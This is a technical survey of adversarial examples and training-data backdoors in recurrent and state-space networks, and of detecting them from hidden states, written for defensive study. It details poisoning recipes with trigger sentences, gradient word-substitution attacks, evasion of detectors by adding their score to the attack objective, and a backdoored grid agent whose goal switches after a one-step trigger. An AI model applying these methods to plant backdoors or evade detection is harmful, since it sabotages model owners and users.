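# Adversarial Inputs and Backdoors in Recurrent Neural Networks, and Their Detection from Internal Activations

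## Recurrent classifiers, their hidden states and the two attacks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time, such as word by word or sound frame by sound frame, and feeds its internal state from each step into the next. Engineers use these networks to classify sequences, for example as spam or legitimate mail, or as favourable or unfavourable film reviews. An attacker can make such a classifier choose the wrong class in two ways. The attacker can alter an input to a normally trained network, which produces an adversarial example, or tamper with the training so that a chosen word, sound or pattern later controls the output, which is called a backdoor. Both attacks must act through the internal state, because the input reaches the output by no other route. Researchers have therefore tried to detect both from the values the network computes internally.

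### From words to a class

A text classifier first replaces each word with a vector of numbers, the word's embedding. Write $x_t$ for the embedding of the $t$-th word. The simplest recurrent network then computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state after word $t$ and $h_0$ is usually all zeros. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ hold the weights that the network learns in training, and they stay the same at every step. The tanh function squeezes each component of the result into the range from −1 to 1. Written out for three words, the rule gives

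$$h_3 = \tanh(W \tanh(W \tanh(U x_1 + b) + U x_2 + b) + U x_3 + b)$$

so the first word still affects the third state, but only after two multiplications by $W$.

To choose a class, the network needs a single vector for the whole text. Often this is the last hidden state, which *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer et al., 2014) describes as a summary of the input sequence. A final layer turns that vector into one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Other designs average the hidden states over all the steps, as in the film-review classifier built for an early attack on sequences in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel et al., 2016). The choice matters to an attacker because every word contributes directly to an average, whereas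 an early word affects the last state only to the extent that later steps have preserved it.

A feed-forward network, by contrast, uses each layer once per input and carries nothing over. Unrolling a recurrent network gives a very deep feed-forward network with one layer per word, but Du, Xie and colleagues point out in *DeepStellar* (2019) that the layers of this unrolled network don't have fixed roles, as those of an ordinary feed-forward network do. Layer 12 may process a negation in one review and an actor's name in the next, and a review of fewer than 12 words has no layer 12. A detector for recurrent networks therefore can't simply compare the same layer across inputs.

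### The LSTM and the GRU

The simple network is bad at holding on to things, because every step overwrites the whole state. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control what enters and leaves it. In the form that Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, use (with the letters matched to the equation above), one step begins with four vectors:

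$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c)$$

From these, the network computes the new cell state,

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

and then the new hidden state,

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component, so each gate scales each component of a vector by a factor between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each component of the old cell state to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ to add. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which the next step's gates and the final layer take as input.

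Small differences in the forget gate compound over many words. If nothing new is added and the gate stays at 0.99, a cell-state component keeps about half its value after 70 words; at 0.9, it keeps less than a thousandth. A gate close to 1 lets an LSTM carry a fact from the first sentence of a review to the last, and also lets a backdoored LSTM retain a trigger long after reading it.

The first LSTMs had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs, and found the forget gate and the final tanh to be its most critical parts. None of the variants was a significant improvement. (Their standard version also lets the gates see the cell state directly, through what they call peephole connections, which many later authors leave out.)

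Cho and colleagues introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to the LSTM but simpler. The GRU has one state vector and two gates. Its reset gate controls how much of the previous state goes into the new candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, and its update gate $z_t$ mixes the previous state with that candidate: $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$.

### Activation patterns and traces

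An activation pattern is the set of values that a network's internal units take on one input, either at one step or over the whole sequence. In an LSTM, a detector can record the hidden state, the cell state, the three gates and, after the last word, the layer just before the output. An LSTM with 128 units computes six vectors of 128 values for every word, so a 71-word review produces about 54,500 values. Most detectors keep only a small part of these, and the choice largely determines what they can detect. For example, a detector that records only the last hidden state misses any cell component whose output gate is closed at that step.

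A trace is the sequence of hidden states a network produces while reading one input. Du and colleagues obtain traces by running the training data through a trained network and storing the state vector at each step. A defender can use the fact that a network reading from left to right produces identical states for two texts until their first difference, so a word inserted in the middle of a review leaves the earlier part of the trace unchanged. This does not hold for bidirectional networks, which also read the text from the last word to the first and combine the states from both passes. Dai and Chen attacked a bidirectional network, in which an inserted word can change the combined state at every position.

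### Four causes of an unexpected class

An unexpected classification is an output class that one would not expect given the input's true content and the network's accuracy on clean data. It has four possible causes, and one film review, an example from Papernot and colleagues, can illustrate them all: "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The writer plainly disliked the film, but suppose a classifier labels the review positive.

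The misclassification may be an ordinary error. Before any tampering, Dai and Chen's network classified 84.5% of 10,000 test reviews correctly and got about 1,550 wrong. The complaint here depends entirely on one negated verb, which a mediocre classifier could easily miss.

The input may be unlike the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term out-of-distribution for data collected at a different time from the training data, and perhaps under different conditions. If the same review were in Danish, the classifier of Papernot and colleagues would receive nearly the same vector over and over, because its dictionary has 10,000 frequent words and one catch-all entry for everything else, and its output would have little to do with the film.

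The third possibility is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a normally trained network misclassifies it. Papernot and colleagues replaced the first word and got "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." Any human reader still takes this clumsy sentence for a complaint, but their classifier labelled it positive.

Finally, the network may contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger is present. Dai and Chen used ordinary sentences as triggers, such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend". Adding that sentence to the complaint about rental night would probably not change a clean classifier's output. The backdoored classifier labels the review positive because its training data included poisoned samples, which were negative reviews that contained the trigger and were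 falsely labeled positive. The class the attacker wants, here "positive", is called the target class. With 100 poisoned samples among 10,000 training reviews and a 15-word trigger, the attack success rate, or the share of triggered reviews classified as positive, was 95.47%. Accuracy on clean reviews was almost unchanged at 84.37%. The attack success rate includes some negative reviews that a clean network would also have classified as positive. NIST also calls this kind of modification a trojan, and adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use so that users don't activate it by accident.

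The output is the same word in all four cases, so an operator can't tell from it which one has occurred. Internal activations might distinguish them, but a detector fitted to the activations of clean reviews will probably give the Danish review as high an anomaly score as the triggered one. Flagging the Danish review as an attack would be a mistake. An ordinary error may produce activations that look normal.

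Some attacks also share features of both categories. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, tested classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence cut one classifier's accuracy from 89.49% to 0.03% on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first. The word works much like a backdoor trigger, but no attacker planted this response, which the classifier learned from a quirk of its ordinary training data.

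### What each attacker needs

An attacker using an adversarial example acts after training, and the network under attack is clean, as Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) stress in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*. An attacker using a backdoor acts twice, first to corrupt the training and later to present the trigger. According to NIST, backdoor poisoning is the only kind of attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the test data.

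That makes backdoors harder in one respect, but the adversarial attacker needs more knowledge of the network. Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who could read the network's architecture and every learned weight, because their method uses the weights to calculate which replacement word will change the output most. Attackers without this access can query the network repeatedly, or build a substitute and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target. Dai and Chen's attacker knows nothing about the architecture or the training algorithm and only has to slip some samples into the training set. In stronger versions of the backdoor attack, the attacker is the contractor who trains the network, or edits its weights directly.

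A backdoor trigger is designed to work on every input, whereas adversarial changes are usually tailored to one. The algorithm of Papernot and colleagues, for example, starts over on each review, swapping words until the predicted class flips. Wallace and colleagues instead searched for short phrases that would mislead a network on any input. For a bidirectional LSTM trained on film reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. Placing "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews cut accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%.

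Wallace and colleagues call these phrases "universal adversarial triggers", an unfortunate name because no backdoor is involved. Below, "trigger" on its own always means what activates a backdoor. A backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, including an innocent sentence, whereas a universal adversarial phrase has to be whatever the search finds. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple heuristics easily catch the gibberish this produces, and aims to generate natural-sounding phrases instead. However, Wallace and colleagues found that their phrases also worked on networks not used in the search, while Yang and colleagues expect a trigger to work only on the network that the attacker has tampered with.

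### Three moments to look inside

A defender can examine activations while cleaning the training data, while the network is handling a live input, or when inspecting a finished model. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) organises the whole field this way. The survey covers image and video classifiers, but the division does not depend on the inputs being visual.

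To clean the training data, the defender runs every training sample through a network trained on that data and looks for samples whose activations differ from those of the rest of their class. This requires the training set and the ability to retrain after removing the suspicious samples, and a company that bought its model from a contractor usually has neither. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) takes this approach. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) does so for LSTMs, without needing a separate set of samples known to be clean. Cleaning does not protect against adversarial examples, which do not alter the training data. NIST adds that it works best when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large fraction of the samples, so an attacker can make the poisoning harder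 to detect by poisoning fewer samples and accepting a weaker backdoor.

Checking live inputs is the only one of these approaches that can catch both attacks, since both eventually require an altered input. It requires read access to the internal values of the running network, which a customer who only sends text to someone else's server does not have. It generally also requires clean data to establish what normal activations look like. The check must also be fast. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a late result is of little use.

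A defender who inspects a finished model must decide whether it contains a backdoor, using the weights and perhaps some clean data, but no example of the trigger. One method that NIST describes trains a second classifier to recognise backdoored networks, and the defender must first train thousands of stand-in networks to serve as its examples. A defender who finds a backdoor can reject the model or try to repair it by pruning or retraining. Again, this inspection cannot detect adversarial examples, because they do not involve tampering with the model.

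### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures the scores without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For example, if three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless reviews score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 89%.

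Once the detector has a threshold, we can calculate three other measures. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags (Guo and colleagues call it the true positive rate). The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. The table compares one invented detector's results in a laboratory test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless reviews and in a live service where one review in a hundred is an attack.

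| | Laboratory test | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless reviews | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Attacks flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless reviews flagged | 50 | 495 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns, but more than five in six of its alarms in the live service are false. AUROC does not reflect this because it ignores how rare attacks are and includes thresholds that no operator would accept. Recall at a low false positive rate is more informative for a detector meant to run continuously on mostly legitimate traffic.

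All these measures also depend on which attacks the testers tried. NIST reports that the researchers Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. A detector's high score against attackers who did not know about it is weak evidence that it will catch attackers who do.

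## How small input changes lead a recurrent network to the wrong class

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show how a tiny change in the input can decide the class. Let the unit compute

$$h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

starting from $h_0 = 0$, and let the network answer "positive" if the last state is above zero and "negative" if it is below. Suppose the first input is +0.05 and all later inputs are zero. The state runs 0.050, 0.075, 0.112, 0.166, 0.244, 0.351 and settles near 0.858. A first input of −0.05 gives the mirror image and the other class. An attacker who can shift that first number by 0.1 therefore controls the answer.

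| Step | First input −0.05 | First input +0.05 | First input +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.050 | 0.050 | 0.462 |
| 2 | −0.075 | 0.075 | 0.600 |
| 4 | −0.166 | 0.166 | 0.791 |
| 6 | −0.351 | 0.351 | 0.847 |
| 8 | −0.619 | 0.619 | 0.857 |
| 10 | −0.799 | 0.799 | 0.858 |

The change grows because of the recurrent weight. Close to zero, tanh hardly bends, so each step multiplies the state by almost 1.5. (With a weight of 0.9 the state would fade back to zero instead.) In general, a small change in the state at step $k$ reaches step $T$ multiplied by

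$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_k} = \prod_{t=k+1}^{T} 1.5\,(1 - h_t^2)$$

Each factor is 1.5 when the state is zero but only about 0.4 when it is 0.858, so the effect of a change depends heavily on its timing. Once the state has settled at 0.858, an input of −0.1 lowers it to 0.830, and two steps later it is back at 0.854. A single input can flip the class from the settled state only if it is below about −1.29, which is 13 times the shift that was enough at the start.

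In a network with many units, the factors are matrices, and a change can grow in some directions while it shrinks in others. An attacker looks for directions in which it grows. In an LSTM, the direct route from one cell state to the next multiplies a change by the forget gate, which never exceeds 1, so this route can preserve the change but can't enlarge it. The change can grow only through the hidden state, which affects the next step's gates and candidate cell state.

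The last column of the table shows an input with clear evidence for "positive" from the start. It reaches the same final state as the tampered sequence, which starts at +0.05, so a detector that records only the final state would not flag the tampered sequence. The clear input reaches 0.6 at the second step and the tampered one only at the eighth, but the untampered sequence that starts at −0.05 stays near zero for just as long. A slow path is therefore a sign of a borderline input, which may or may not have been tampered with.

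### Gradients through an unrolled network

By 2016, researchers could fool image classifiers by calculating how the output would respond to a change in each pixel. This was harder for recurrent networks because the usual chain rule does not apply directly to a loop. Papernot and colleagues removed the loop by unrolling the network, so that ordinary differentiation could give the sensitivity of every output to every input step. Training uses nearly the same calculation, but the attacker uses it to change the inputs instead of the weights.

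How an attacker uses the gradient depends on the kind of input. Sound samples and sensor readings are continuous, so the attacker can add a small amount in the harmful direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, shifting every input value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With text, the gradient points to a slightly different embedding, and usually no word has that embedding. Papernot and colleagues therefore chose the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the original in the direction closest to the gradient's. This always produces a real word, but the change is no longer small, as when "Excellent" replaced "I" in the complaint about rental night.

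The LSTM correctly classified all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews and 78.21% of 500 test reviews. The attack made it misclassify every training review by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, where reviews averaged 71.06 words. This result is less impressive because the attack could replace any number of words and did not have to preserve a review's meaning. A person might also be unsure how to classify a negative review after several of its words had been replaced with strong praise.

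They also attacked a simple recurrent network that outputs a sequence of numbers instead of a class. In their one example, changing the input mainly at steps 4 and 6 altered chosen output values at steps 5 and 8. They left a proper measurement of how reliably this works to future work, but the example shows that an attacker can change the input at one step to alter the output at a later one.

### Disguising attacks on a computer network

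An attacker trying to evade an intrusion detector has much less freedom than one rewriting film reviews. In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2020), Hartl, Bachl and colleagues at TU Wien trained a three-layer LSTM to classify a network connection as an attack or benign after each packet. It uses only information that encryption leaves visible, such as port numbers, packet lengths and the time between packets. On two public datasets with over two million connections each, it classified 99.7% and 98.3% of connections correctly, but it detected only 72.6% of the attacks in the second.

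The simulated attacker could only lengthen packets and increase the time between them. It could alter only the packets it sent itself, except in botnet and backdoor traffic, where the attacker controls both ends. The strongest of the three methods that Hartl and colleagues tried looks for the smallest total change that makes the detector label the connection harmless. It succeeded for about 80% of attack connections. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) did worst. For one type of port scan, the detector still caught at least 66% of cases whatever the attacker did. But a high detection rate on unaltered attacks did not guarantee that the detector would catch altered versions. It easily recognised one slow denial-of-service attack that was also surprisingly easy to disguise.

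The detector's confidence rose over the first few packets and then stayed close to 1, and changes to later packets barely affected it. The one-unit network is similarly easy to push into the other class at the start and hard to push once it has settled. More surprisingly, an attacker can mislead a network by changing features that it can do without. The attacker here used packet length and timing, and neither seemed to matter much for accuracy. When Hartl and colleagues trained a version of the detector that could handle missing features, leaving out packet length lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and leaving out timing had no measurable effect.

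Removing both features stopped these attacks completely. Accuracy per connection fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%, but accuracy per packet fell from 99.1% to 96.7%, which suggests the detector needed more packets to recognise an attack. The other defence was adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with correct labels to the training data and keeps updating them as the network learns. After a few rounds, the same attack method could no longer disguise a significant number of connections in most categories, and accuracy on ordinary traffic was essentially unchanged.

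### Attacking the states themselves

The attacks so far aim at the output, and the hidden states change as a by-product. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, aimed at the states. In an LSTM, the hidden state normally tends to rise with the previous hidden state and with the current cell state. Their method picks a step at random and searches for an input change that increases

$$h_{t-1} + c_t - h_t$$

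added up over the layers. This pushes the first two vectors up and the third down, against their usual relation. A second term rewards changes that bring rarely used state values into play. The correct class appears nowhere in this objective. The idea is that a network forced into unfamiliar states will make mistakes.

One test network was a one-layer LSTM that classified 96.88% of handwritten test digits correctly. The method fooled it on 348 of 500 digits (69.6%). An earlier tool, testRNN, alters inputs directly without using the relation between the states, and its best result was 63 successes in 2,000 attempts. The testRNN results came from a different implementation of the network, so the comparison is only rough.

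The other three networks were a language model, a spelling corrector and a speech recogniser, none of which outputs a single class. Guo, Zhao and colleagues' attack made the transcript worse for all 20 speech recordings, compared with 90% of them for a method based on FGSM. On the spelling corrector, their attack's advantage was under three percentage points. They also measured how many hidden units ever had the largest value in their layer, and how widely the cell states ranged. These totals differed by less than 5% between attack methods and were little help in judging how much damage an attack did.

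### More recent measurements

Those experiments date from 2016 to 2020. Newer experiments use stronger attacks, and networks with ordinary training do no better against them. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, attacked a bidirectional LSTM on film reviews it had not seen in training. The attacker could replace words only with near-synonyms, which rules out tricks such as "Excellent". Accuracy still fell from 89.1% to between 0.2% and 1.6%, depending on the attack. A convolutional network, which is feed-forward, did almost as badly, so recurrence can't be the main cause.

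Their defence aims to reduce the growth factors from the one-unit example. They calculate an upper limit on how strongly a change in each component of the input and the previous state could affect the next hidden state. Training then penalises the sum of these limits, which fell from 96.5 to 45.3 for the LSTM. Accuracy under the same attacks rose to between 76.8% and 84.3%, with no loss on clean reviews. This is a large improvement, but the defence covers only word-for-word replacement, not insertions or deletions.

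State-space models are newer networks that also carry a running state. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them on small colour photographs, each fed in as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. After ordinary training, all five fell below 1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks. Adversarial training raised this to between 26% and 33%, but considerably reduced accuracy on clean images.

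| Network and task | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Under attack, with defence | Clean, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM, film reviews (Bouri and Saoud) | 89.1% | 0.2–1.6% | 76.8–84.3% | 89.6% |
| Convolutional network, film reviews (Bouri and Saoud) | 89.7% | 0.6–2.6% | 76.3–84.3% | 90.2% |
| S4 state-space model, photographs (Qi and colleagues) | 78.8% | 1.0% | 30.9% | 64.7% |
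| Mamba state-space model, photographs (Qi and colleagues) | 72.6% | 0.4% | 33.1% | 58.7% |

The film-review figures are not comparable with the photograph figures because the attacks and defences differ. Bouri and Saoud also tested their defence on S4 with film reviews, where accuracy under attack reached only 42.6% to 52.6%.

The equations suggest why state-space models might be hard to protect. An S4 layer updates its state without a tanh, as $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, and outputs $y_t = C h_t$. A change of ε in the input at step $k$ therefore moves the output at step $t$ by exactly $C A^{t-k} B\,\varepsilon$, whatever the other inputs are. Unlike the one-unit network, the layer never settles into a state where it resists small changes. Qi and colleagues prove that the expected output error of such a layer has a lower limit that training can reduce only by changing the layer's own parameters.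 This limit is proportional to the square of the average perturbation, so it is zero for attacks whose changes cancel out on average. Mamba calculates $B$, $C$ and the size of its time step from the input, so an altered input also changes how much of the earlier state the model keeps. According to their analysis, this removes the fixed lower limit but lets the error grow almost without limit.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can use short pieces of text to overwrite the model's running state, which makes the model much worse at retrieving information from a long document. Despite its name, the attack does not change the training data. Transformers, which access earlier words directly, do not show the same severe decline.

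Forecasting results support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence about classification. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), an FGSM attack multiplied Mamba's squared error by 17 and a Transformer's by less than 2. The paper does not rank the two models on this result because neither had any meaningful skill at predicting returns. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) found that an attack's effect can depend as much on the data as on the model. Attacks on one state-space forecaster raised its average error on San Francisco traffic from 0.012 to 0.069 but barely changed its error on US births.

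A network can also look robust because the attack was poor. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers of short time series. On one dataset, a ten-step version of FGSM changed only 11% of an LSTM's predictions, compared with 36% for the single-step version. More steps should strengthen the attack, so the gradients were probably misleading. When they trained a second network to perturb the inputs, the best version changed 67% of the predictions. In a more extreme case from the experiments of Qi and colleagues, S4 was adversarially trained on handwritten digits and scored 99.92% against the kind of attack used in training, but 0.26% against AutoAttack.

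Random noise usually does far less harm than chosen changes of a similar size, because it rarely points in a direction that the network amplifies. In *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder in Classification* (2026), raising one type of signal noise from the mildest of five levels to the strongest lowered a GRU's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 0.856 to 0.805, and an LSTM's from 0.855 to 0.810. Random shifts in timing did more damage, and scores were about 0.50 even at the mildest level.

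The film-review results suggest that an LSTM's gates offer little protection against a determined attacker. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) hypothesizes that the gates filter out adversarial changes as they do some noise, but its LSTM reads each connection as a single step, so the forget gate has no earlier state to keep or discard.

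### Whether the attack leaves an unusual trace

If a small input change flips the class, the network must have amplified it somewhere, and the amplified difference is present in the hidden states. Qi and colleagues found that the gap between the features of clean and attacked images widened as the features passed through the state-space part of every model they tested. In Mamba, after one form of adversarial training, the gap grew more than fortyfold.

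An attacker who wants to change the input as little as possible also tends to stop just past the boundary between the classes. Hartl and colleagues required the detector to be only 55% confident that the connection was harmless, whereas it was usually almost certain after a few packets. A trace that stays near the boundary for the whole sequence would stand out in such a network.

In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that monitor a car's internal network for abnormal messages. An attacker with full knowledge of the system reduced its performance by up to 60%. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the changes sometimes made the malicious messages easier to detect.

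A defender never sees the clean version of an attacked input, which is the main difficulty in detection. The defender therefore can't measure the gap between two versions of the same image, as Qi and colleagues did. A detector has to test whether the attacked trace lies outside the range of clean traces in general. That range is wide, since it includes traces from mixed reviews, rare words and close calls like the sequence that starts at −0.05. Synonym attacks are hard to detect this way because every replacement is an ordinary word with roughly the same meaning as the original.

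Some attacks may hardly change the internal states. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that do part of their reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. Attacks changed these vectors substantially in text models, but much less in models that also take images. In the image models, replacing the vectors with zeros made almost no difference to accuracy, so an attack could change the answer without going through them. A detector therefore has to monitor the states that the output depends on.

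An attacker can also try to evade detection by making a slightly larger change to the input, which can carry the state well past the boundary into the territory of the wrong class. An attacker who knows the weights can go further and add the detector's score to the quantity that the search minimises. The search can then use gradients both to change the class and to make the trace look ordinary, although doing both will usually require a larger change to the input.

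## How a backdoor is stored and triggered in a recurrent network

A backdoor attacker creates a weakness during training instead of searching for an existing one. For a backdoor to work in a recurrent network, the network must learn to associate the trigger with the target class, and its states must retain some record of the trigger until the network produces an output, which may be hundreds of steps later.

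### Teaching the network a trigger

Dai and Chen copied randomly chosen negative reviews, inserted the trigger sentence into each copy, and labelled the copies positive. They added these poisoned samples to the training set without changing the training procedure. According to their description, the original reviews stay in the set, so the network trains on both versions of each review, with opposite labels.

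Training then favours the trigger. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to "positive". Under the usual loss function, a sample labelled positive raises the score for "positive" in proportion to $1 - p$, and a sample labelled negative lowers it in proportion to $p$. Suppose the network has already learned to recognise complaints and gives $p = 0.05$ to both copies of a review. The poisoned copy pushes the score up with a strength of 0.95, while the original pushes it down with a strength of only 0.05.

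The network could lower its loss on the poisoned reviews by treating words such as "dull" as praise, but it would then misclassify clean negative reviews that use those words, and training on those reviews would counteract the change. Clean reviews hardly ever contain the trigger sentence, so training on them does almost nothing to stop the network from treating that sentence as praise. Once the trigger alone raises $p$ to 0.99, the error $1 - p$, which scales the update from each poisoned review, falls to 0.01, and the network nearly stops learning from those reviews.

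The individual words in "I watched this 3D movie" are common in film reviews, so the network has to respond to their combination. A recurrent network can do this because its state after "3D" depends on the words before it.

Dai and Chen inserted the trigger sentence at random positions, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, so that the network would learn to respond to it anywhere and an attacker could later put it wherever it reads naturally. They tried triggers of 5, 10 and 15 words and between 50 and 500 poisoned samples. For each combination, they trained five networks and tested them on 300 negative reviews containing the trigger. The table gives the attack success rates for some of the combinations.

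| Poisoned samples added to 10,000 reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Even the weakest attack made the network call 57.5% of these reviews positive, while a clean network would probably have misclassified about 15% of them. Longer triggers helped when there were few poisoned samples, possibly because a longer sentence has more steps in which to move the state, though Dai and Chen did not test this explanation. With 200 or more poisoned samples, trigger length made little difference. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 83.5% and 84.4% in every combination, against 84.5% for the clean network, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

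*Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, describes the backdoor as a mapping from trigger to target class that outweighs the rest of the text. Removing the trigger sentence restores the correct label. The paper's defence builds on this by scoring each word by how much it changes the hidden state.

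### How the cell state keeps the trigger

In an LSTM, the natural place to keep a record of the trigger is the cell state. Take one component of $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, and suppose that reading the trigger at step $k$ sets that component to 1. If later words add nothing to it, its value $n$ steps later is the product of the forget gates since then:

$$c_{k+n} = f_{k+1} \times f_{k+2} \times \dots \times f_{k+n}$$

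If the gate has a constant value $f$, the fraction of the stored value that remains after $n$ steps is $f^n$. This is about 0.61 after 50 steps when $f = 0.99$, and about 0.001 after 10 steps when $f = 0.5$.

| Steps since the trigger | Gate at 0.5 | Gate at 0.99 | Gate at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.605 | 0.951 |
| 250 | almost 0 | 0.081 | 0.779 |
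| 500 | almost 0 | 0.007 | 0.606 |

In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) measure this decay in each unit by its forgetting time, $T = -1/\log f$, the number of steps in which the value shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). The forgetting time is roughly 99 steps for a gate of 0.99 and 1.4 steps for a gate of 0.5.

The reviews in Dai and Chen's experiment had up to 500 words, and a gate of 0.99 would leave very little of a trigger after 500 steps. But their network was bidirectional. Such networks usually combine the final states of both passes, and if theirs did, one pass would read the trigger no more than about 250 steps before finishing. A trigger in the middle of a long review would then be the hardest to retain.

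For this formula, Mahto and colleagues assume that all later inputs are zero and that the hidden state does not affect the forget gate or the candidate values. Real text violates both assumptions, which can shorten or lengthen the memory. A single word that lowers the gate to 0.01 erases as much as 458 steps at 0.99. The hidden state can also refresh the stored value. If the gate is 0.9 and the network adds 0.1 at every step while the value is 1, the value stays at 1 indefinitely, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. If the trigger never appears, the value stays at its initial 0 because the network adds nothing. The component works like a switch, similar to the one-unit network in the previous section, which had two settled states and needed a strong input to move between them.

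Modeling ordinary language also requires long memory. Mahto and colleagues built a clean language model in which some units had forgetting times in the thousands of steps, and it predicted English text slightly better than a standard LSTM, mostly because it did better on rare words. Slow forgetting is therefore not a sign of tampering, and a defender looking for a backdoor has to examine what the slow units store.

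### A goal that switches after one step

Yang and colleagues examined how a trigger affects the individual units of an LSTM, whereas Dai and Chen measured only their network's outputs. Yang and colleagues' network was an agent rather than a text classifier, and it chose an action at each step as it moved around a simulated grid.

The agent started at the bottom of the grid and had to reach a destination without falling into randomly placed holes. It could observe only the three-by-three block of squares around it, so it had to remember where it had been. The user wanted it to go to the top right, but the attacker, who controlled the whole training process, wanted it to go to the top left whenever a trigger had appeared. The trigger was a coloured patch that appeared in the agent's view for a single step.

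The agent learned this rule by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It received 1 for reaching the correct destination, −1 for falling into a hole or going to the wrong place, and nothing until the attempt ended. In normal training runs, the correct destination was always the user's. In the other runs, the trigger appeared at a random step, and from then on the correct destination was the attacker's. Training started with simple grids before moving to harder ones, and included more of whichever kind of run the agent was doing worse at.

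Because the patch disappeared after one step, the agent could earn the reward only by retaining the fact that it had appeared.

Yang and colleagues compared two agents with the same network, an LSTM with 64 units in its first layer and 32 in its second. Both trained on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes, where their success rates without the trigger were 94.8% and 93.4%. The researchers then ran 1,000 trials on each of several other grids.

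| Grid | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 15 × 15, 15 holes | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19 × 19, 19 holes | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23 × 23, no holes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23 × 23, 23 holes | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

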